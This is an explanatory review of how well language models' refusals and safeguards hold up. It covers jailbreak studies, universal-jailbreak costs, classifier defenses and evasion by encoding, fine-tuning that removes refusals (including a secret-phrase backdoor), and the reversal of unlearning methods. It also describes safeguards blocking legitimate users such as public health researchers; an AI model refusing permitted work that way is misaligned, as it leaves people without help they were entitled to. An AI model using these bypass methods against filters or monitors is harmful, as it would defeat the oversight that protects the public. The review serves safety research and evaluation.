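These figures don't measure the danger from weapons requests. The tests covered many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity, and Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts. Each model was tested with only about five conversational attacks on most subjects, far too few for a reliable rate.

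Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. They did this by gradually steering each conversation around the model's restrictions. The article's headline also gives success rates of up to 88 percent. That matches the highest figure in Cisco's May report, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast on harmful requests of all kinds, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

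Ordinary conversation can be enough to talk a model out of a trained refusal. In February 2026, testers from Alice imitated lone actors looking for guidance on biology and explosives, and at first only hinted at a harmful purpose. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, concluded from these tests that malicious users often don't need sophisticated jailbreaks.

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm then explained how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations, according to the BBC report *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak works, the model "will talk about any topic" and volunteers suggestions about other harmful ones. This shows that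 a jailbreak could bypass refusals on many topics, but not how often it worked or whether the instructions were correct.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has weak safeguards in cybersecurity. The US standards agency NIST reported that the UK institute and its US counterpart found that these safeguards allow the model to help develop cyberattack tools. The model was also less capable than its leading American rivals. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

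### Why a small failure rate can be too high

By the formula for repeated independent attempts, a model that gives dangerous help 2 percent of the time will do so at least once in a hundred attempts with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

Thirty-five attempts are enough for an even chance of getting past the refusal at least once. To keep that chance below 1 percent over a hundred attempts, the refusal would have to fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. A test with a few hundred prompts is too small to establish whether a model is that reliable.

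Real attempts aren't independent, which sometimes helps the defender. A model that has refused a message once will probably refuse it again. In the extreme case, 2 percent of wordings always work and the others never do. The average success rate is still 2 percent, but someone who picks a wording at random and sends it a hundred times also has only a 2 percent chance of success. More generally, if the success probability $q$ varies between wordings, the chance that at least one of $k$ repeats of the same wording succeeds is

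$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^k\right]\ \le\ 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^k$$

The right-hand side is the usual formula applied to the average success rate, so that formula overstates what mere repetition can achieve.

Attackers learn from refusals and can reuse whatever works. Researchers call an attack that works on many different dangerous requests a universal jailbreak, and it can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a project needs 50 separate answers. At a 2 percent success rate per attempt, getting them all would take about 2,500 attempts. With an attack that works three-quarters of the time, it would take about 67, plus the effort of finding the attack if the attacker can't copy it from someone else.

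Another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how misleading a low failure rate can be. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3 percent of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. If those attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about a 26 percent chance of getting harmful help at least once. With one short, reusable attack, the model complied with up to 99.4 percent of requests. FAR.AI also reported in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field tested.

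### Some models have become much harder to break

Talking models like these out of a refusal takes almost no effort, but other developers have done much better. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which counts only if it reliably extracts forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

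Seven hours is a fortyfold increase, but it is still less than one working day for a determined expert. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Davies called time a rough measure, since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and Davies added that attackers' methods become more sophisticated whenever defenses improve.

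The improvement is uneven across subjects and companies. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Biology is among the best-defended fields because companies have focused on it. Among the latest models from different companies, the time needed ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

In July 2026, FAR.AI used software to combine known jailbreak techniques into a vast range of attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that it cost $58 to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that was universal in every field tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding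 a universal attack cost an estimated sum of less than $300.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would probably cost more than $14,000. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that expert-guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weak models as random search. It found none in the two strong models or in the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

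The $14,000 is an impressive lower limit, but it applies to one kind of search, and a different kind may be cheaper. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 states that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch, some of them within hours. The institute's testers had extensive "grey-box" access, which let them see more of the system than an ordinary user can, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests.

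GNET reports that people also jailbroke Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 with very strict safeguards. Anthropic implied that a single jailbreak method had prompted a government order against the model. FAR.AI published its results seven weeks after the launch, so the model it tested may already have had better defenses than at launch.

### Classifiers around the model

Much of this progress comes from safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that estimates how likely a text is to be dangerous. An input classifier screens the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier screens the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway.

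An attacker must then get past the classifiers as well as the refusal. If an attack gets past the model's refusal 10 percent of the time and past the classifiers 5 percent of the time, and the two are independent, it succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. Assuming independence is again too optimistic, since a disguise that gets past the refusal may also get past an input classifier. An output classifier is harder to evade this way because it checks the answer, which must contain the dangerous information to be useful. But the answer may be disguised too. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a capable model could converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret.

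Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In a 2025 test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, adding the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing by about 24 percent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needs less computing, in which a simple classifier checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more computing. The second classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it is harder to evade by splitting up a request. The system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and performed well in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. xAI's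 published miss rates for biology requests show that not every company's filters are this good.

At a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05 percent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would block about 500 of them. These would tend to come from people with good reasons to ask about dangerous things. According to Constantin, Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more of these people. This is one reason to use the strictest classifiers only for a few subjects, and it helps explain why an attacker may need hours to get a model's help with biology but only minutes to get the same model's help with something else.

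It's hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from refusal training and how much from classifiers, because the institute and FAR.AI attacked whole systems and companies improved both safeguards at once. Cisco's tests left out product-level filters, and even the model that did best in conversation failed 8 percent of the time. The attacks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest it's still fairly easy to talk a model out of a refusal when training is its only safeguard.

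A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for repeated attempts and close the account of someone who has sent 30 suspicious messages, so the attacker may never reach a hundred. When it discovers a new jailbreak, it can retrain the classifier and protect every user at once.

These defenses don't work for an open-weight model, because its owner can leave the classifier out. The developer can't see failed attempts or fix copies that people have already downloaded. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A little further training can remove the refusals altogether, so owners don't have to search for a jailbreak.

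## How little fine-tuning does it take to remove a refusal?

A person who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals with very little data. In many published tests, 10 to 100 examples were enough, although developers use thousands or millions to train the refusals. Removing refusals takes less data because refusal training changes only a small part of what a model does.

### Why refusals are shallow

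*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around a model's abilities. The researchers used models small enough to inspect in detail. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned to count how often any of several symbols occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count only one of them. The model seemed to have lost its original ability, but a simple probe could still read the old answers from its internal activity. The ability came back when the researchers removed a few weights or briefly trained the model on its original data. A model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, so the wrapper was at first only a plausible explanation of refusals.

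Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for something similar in real chat models. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y\mid u;\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid u,y_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly in the probabilities they gave the first few tokens. After that, the chat models continued a harmful answer much as the base models would.

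The first few words of an answer strongly affect the rest. The Llama chat model began 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1 percent when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot." The base model had learned in pretraining that people who write that they can't do something rarely do it in the next sentence, so refusal training only has to teach the opening.

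The usual training doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People write example refusals that refuse from the start. When developers train a model on its own answers, a model that always refuses at the start never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the training can't penalize it.

Refusals are easy to undo because they depend mostly on the first few tokens of a response. The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's raw score is $p-1$. If refusal training has lowered the probability of a helpful opening token to 0.001, the gradient is close to its maximum size of 1. For a later token that already has a probability of 0.9, the gradient is only about a tenth as large. Fine-tuning on harmful examples therefore acts mostly on the few tokens that determine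 whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Qi and colleagues made refusals deeper by training a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak. A more recent method, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. These results mostly concern attacks on the model's input and output, and it's less clear how much depth helps against fine-tuning. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, called deeper training necessary but not sufficient.

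Refusals also look shallow from inside the model. At each stage of its calculation, a model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list that can be present to varying degrees. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each on which refusal depended. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to one model to list the health benefits of yoga.

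Suppressing the direction takes no fine-tuning, and it did little damage. In all but two of the models, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and math stayed within the margin of error. Accuracy fell on a test about misinformation and stereotypes, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss. In Llama-2 7B, the attack succeeded 23 percent of the time with the developer's default system prompt and 80 percent without it, but anyone who has the weights can delete the prompt.

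The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks like a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 kinds of refusal have related but distinct directions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that suppressing one direction worked less reliably in four models that reason before answering, and typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Refusal may be more closely tied to general ability in these models, but this doesn't protect them much, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals with less damage.

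### Removing refusals on purpose

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned the model on 10 harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. The same 10 examples raised the rate for the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3 to 50 percent, and 50 examples raised it to 80 percent.

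A company that hosts its model can inspect the data customers send, but OpenAI's checks did not stop any of these attacks. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing explicitly harmful and mainly taught the model to be obedient, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87 percent. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests but to 63.3 percent when a secret phrase was present. They told OpenAI about the attacks before publication, so those attacks may no longer work, but Casper and colleagues' 2026 review still counts fine-tuning services as vulnerable.

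The evidence for open-weight models is newer and broader. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with up to eight billion weights against nine attacks, most of them kinds of fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. The study counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

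Without the limit on lost ability, the attack with the highest harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model agrees to any request, but its answers may not be very useful. An attacker therefore needs some skill or patience to find settings that remove refusals while preserving the model's ability, or needs to copy someone else's settings.

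Larger models were no harder to attack. With 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues brought Llama-3-70B to a score of 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, slightly higher than the eight-billion-weight versions. They used LoRA, a technique that makes fine-tuning much cheaper by training only a small add-on to the weights. An earlier attack of this type cut a 70-billion-weight model's refusal rate to about 1 percent, for less than $200 on a single graphics card, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*.

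Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive fine-tuning, but those that Hossain and colleagues tested mostly failed. The most promising one lowered a Llama model's worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45 percent to about 18 percent, even before any attack. Some defenses did better against a weak attack that used 2 percent harmful data and stopped after 64 steps. One of them, tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that screens its customers' data and limits their training, but it's of little use for open weights, because the attacker chooses the data and decides when to stop.

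Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025, it tested the effect of further training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0 percent, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, the model scored above the human experts, though some of that gain came from the biology training. OpenAI gave no separate cost for removing the refusals, and its researchers imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars for the whole effort, so the result shows that refusals can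 be removed but not how little it would cost.

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of fine-tuning it themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that versions stripped of their refusals circulate on the same public sites as the originals, and that large open-weight models have lost their safeguards within days of release. The article describes a test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism, each a single message without a jailbreak. Overall, the models fully refused 57 percent of the time, but the two stripped versions in the test complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Someone who downloaded either one would have few refusals left to remove, though its answers wouldn't necessarily be correct.

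According to the same article, someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, on July 27, 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and at that time no one outside Moonshot had reported whether its refusals were harder to remove. Few people own the hardware to run a model that large, but a hosting company could run a copy with its refusals removed and sell access to it.

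### Removing them by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it to. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment with newer models on a much larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and 1,600 examples per main run. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows this share before fine-tuning and its range in the runs that crossed that threshold.

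| Model | Before (%) | After, in weakened runs (%) | Weakened runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34–59 | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23–34 | 9 of 15 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46–92 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18–24 | 4 of 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13–22 | 9 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training all weights | 0.7 | 54–84 | 9 of 9 |

The type of data made a large difference. Across the seven models in the main experiment, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and a collection of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. Math word problems weakened them in only one model, and medical exam questions in none. A likely reason is that general instruction data contain many examples of a model doing what it is told, so training on them makes the model start every reply by helping, while training on math problems builds a narrower habit.

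A model could become less likely to refuse because it has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or because the distinction has less effect on its answers. To separate these explanations, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others.

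So the information that a request is harmful is still in the model, but much less of it reaches the point where the answer starts. This fits Qi, Panda and colleagues' finding about the first few tokens. Detecting information with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be enough to make refusals collapse while general ability declines only mildly, and that a few safety examples can restore the refusals. Restoring them with so few examples would be hard if the model had to relearn what is harmful.

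*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys further causes that researchers have suggested. Refusals may depend on a small share of the weights, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Pretraining also uses far more data than refusal training, which may make a model tend to revert toward its earlier behavior. These explanations are compatible.

An ordinary customer may weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it and not notice. Qi, Zeng and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original safeguards to carry over. The tutor may do its job well but also answer questions that the original model would have refused. The company should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, on the exact version it plans to use, because results can vary between runs. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the same model on the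 same data with different random seeds produced versions that differed by as much as 26 percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests.

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data helps somewhat. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 1,000 of them with the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 22.1 percent of the time instead of 31.8 percent. That was still four times the original model's rate. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one. These measures can protect a careful customer from accidents, but an attacker won't use them.

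Fine-tuning on harmless data usually does less damage than fine-tuning on harmful data. Hossain and colleagues reported an average harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

### The safety gap

The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from FAR.AI, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

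They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying two measurements. The first, $A$, is the model's accuracy on the WMDP benchmark, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The second, $C$, is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with. If a prime marks the values after the safeguards are gone, the gap is

$$G=A'C'-AC$$

Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The original Llama models typically complied with less than 5 percent of requests about biological weapons, and the fine-tuned ones with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP hardly changed, staying at about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model and 85 percent for the largest.

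The gap grew with model size in both families. With the safeguards in place, $AC$ stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size, because $C$ was close to zero. Once fine-tuning has raised $C$, the product depends mainly on $A$. If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 90 percent of requests, $A'C'$ would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. Removing refusals from a more capable model therefore exposes more knowledge. A developer who tests models only with their safeguards on would see almost no increase in danger with size.

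Knowledge probably rises more steeply with model size than these numbers suggest. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, and a quarter of its guesses are right, an accuracy of 55 percent means it can answer about 40 percent of the questions without guessing, and an accuracy of 85 percent means about 80 percent. That share would double while accuracy rises by only a little more than half. The smallest model's share may be lower still, since the exam shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found also raise scores.

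In other ways the measure may exaggerate the danger. It combines willingness to answer one set of questions with accuracy on another, easier set. Fine-tuning also made the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, which multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal. The larger models lost less, and they also had more knowledge to begin with. Suppressing the refusal direction instead caused almost no loss of quality, although the researchers couldn't try this on the largest model. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that two model families aren't enough to show that the gap always grows with size.

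Refusal training lowers only $C$, which an attacker can raise again by fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. Unlearning and pretraining data filtering are meant to lower $A$, so that a model would be less able to give dangerous help even without refusals.

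## Can dangerous knowledge be taken out of a model's weights?

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without repeating pretraining. But the methods researchers have tested on finished models mostly hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Removal works better when developers prepare for it before pretraining, by confining the knowledge to a part of the network that they can delete later. So far, researchers have shown this only in fairly small models.

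### Changing a finished model

The best-known unlearning method for weapons knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside the WMDP benchmark. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and its activations are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that one layer, $\ell$, produces useless activations for hazardous text.

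Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ the activations for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The developer picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 at the start and keeps it fixed. With $F$ for the forget text and $R$ for the retain text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

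The first term pulls the activations for every hazardous token toward the same point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ sets the point's distance from the origin. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations. If the activations for all these tokens end up near one point, the later layers also have little information for telling the tokens apart. The second term penalizes any change in the activations on retain text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

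The biology forget text consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity forget text came from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain text was a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled harmless biology and computing texts as retain text, but training on text so close to the forget topics risked teaching the model what it was supposed to lose. Training changed only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

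In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above chance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Results for the larger Yi-34B were similar. Most of the damage was to neighboring subjects, with scores dropping sharply on introductory virology and computer security but holding up on college biology and computer science. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

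RMU also seemed to withstand jailbreaks. An automated attack that adds optimized strings of characters to a question got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Still, Li and colleagues suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it," since it changes just three layers. They didn't design it to survive fine-tuning, but a company that hosts its own model can apply RMU after a customer fine-tunes it.

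Circuit breaking also redirects activations, but without a fixed target. It trains the model until its activations on harmful text are orthogonal to what they were, meaning at right angles to them. The cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, so the first term of the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\in F}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(t),h_0(t))\bigr)$$

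A second term again keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. When a model trained this way begins a harmful answer, its activations shift away from their original values and the answer tends to become incoherent.

Latent adversarial training adds an attacker to the training process. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that brings out the unwanted knowledge or behavior. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the model safe even with that change:

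$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta)$$

A jailbreak can only affect a model by changing its activations, so training the model to withstand such changes might protect against jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet. Developers can combine this training with other methods, including RMU.

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks instead. At each step, the developer makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a few steps, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then changes the original weights in a way that would have made the attack less successful. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, the loss is

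$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

TAR takes a lot of compute because each training step includes a small fine-tuning run. It also trains the model only against the kinds of attack the developer thought to include.

### Getting the knowledge back

Fine-tuning on ten passages of ordinary biology can undo most of the effect of RMU. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten samples from the biology retain set, which excludes the hazardous material. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9 to 61.6 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. That is about 400 more correct answers, far more than the model could have learned from ten unrelated passages. Accuracy on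 MMLU fell by less than 2 points.

They could also recover the knowledge without any fine-tuning. Like refusals, RMU turned out to depend on directions in the activations, and removing those directions while the model ran raised accuracy to 64.7 percent. Deleting the 0.9 percent of weights that mattered most for suppressing the hazardous knowledge raised it to 54.0 percent. Placing a string of characters found by an improved version of the automated jailbreak before each question raised it to 53.9 percent. Finding the string requires access to the weights, but anyone could then type it. With this attack, though, the model was often wrong and overconfident when it had to answer in its own words instead of choosing an option.

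Łucki and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on these subjects. The same ten-sample attack brought the refusing model to 57.0 percent, slightly below the RMU model. On this evidence, RMU protects against fine-tuning no better than refusal training does.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each version in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six altered the model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP-Bio for some of the methods. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of the model's conversation.

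| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking did best overall when nobody tampered with the model. It barely harmed the model's conversational ability, and the most effective input attack raised accuracy by only 2 points. But tampering restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help in this test. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

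TAR held up far better against tampering, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that two safeguards against fine-tuning, one of them TAR, failed in 16 to 96 percent of cases even without fine-tuning.

The input attacks in the table probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The best of them brought RMU only to 34 percent, while Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9 percent on a different model with an attack they designed for the purpose.

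### Testing whether a fact is gone

Some of the tampering attacks trained the model on papers from the forget domain, which leaves some doubt about how much it remembered and how much it relearned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that separates the two.

They began with an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the training data had given that date. If a model has really lost this fact, its weights should look the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. Let $Y$ be the answer to the question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then removal means

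$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but an attack can show that it isn't zero.

Deeb and Roger collected facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, where knowing one doesn't help with guessing another. They tried to make a model unlearn all of these facts, then fine-tuned it on 628 questions about four-fifths of them and tested it on 157 questions about the rest. If accuracy on those 157 questions recovers, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

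Fine-tuning brought back most of the lost accuracy when Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that trains the model to predict the forget text badly, and one that trains it on wrong answers. They used historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case where the model stayed useful, accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Both numbers include lucky guesses, so the share of knowledge that came back may be somewhat lower. If the original model scored 65 percent on four-option questions, 88 percent of that would be 57, which is 32 of the original's 40 points above chance, or about 80 percent.

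The result was different for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, close to guessing. Researchers often test unlearning on fictional facts taught this way, which probably makes it look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

The test can't prove that a fact is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different way, training the model to reveal some of them might not make it reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts, and it's hard to see how anyone could split a skill such as programming into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

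### Why hiding is easier than erasing

Unlearning methods train a model to change how it processes hazardous text or what it writes about it. Training can produce these changes in many ways, most of which don't require erasing the dangerous knowledge. Developers don't know which weights hold that knowledge, and the training loss doesn't depend on whether it is still there.

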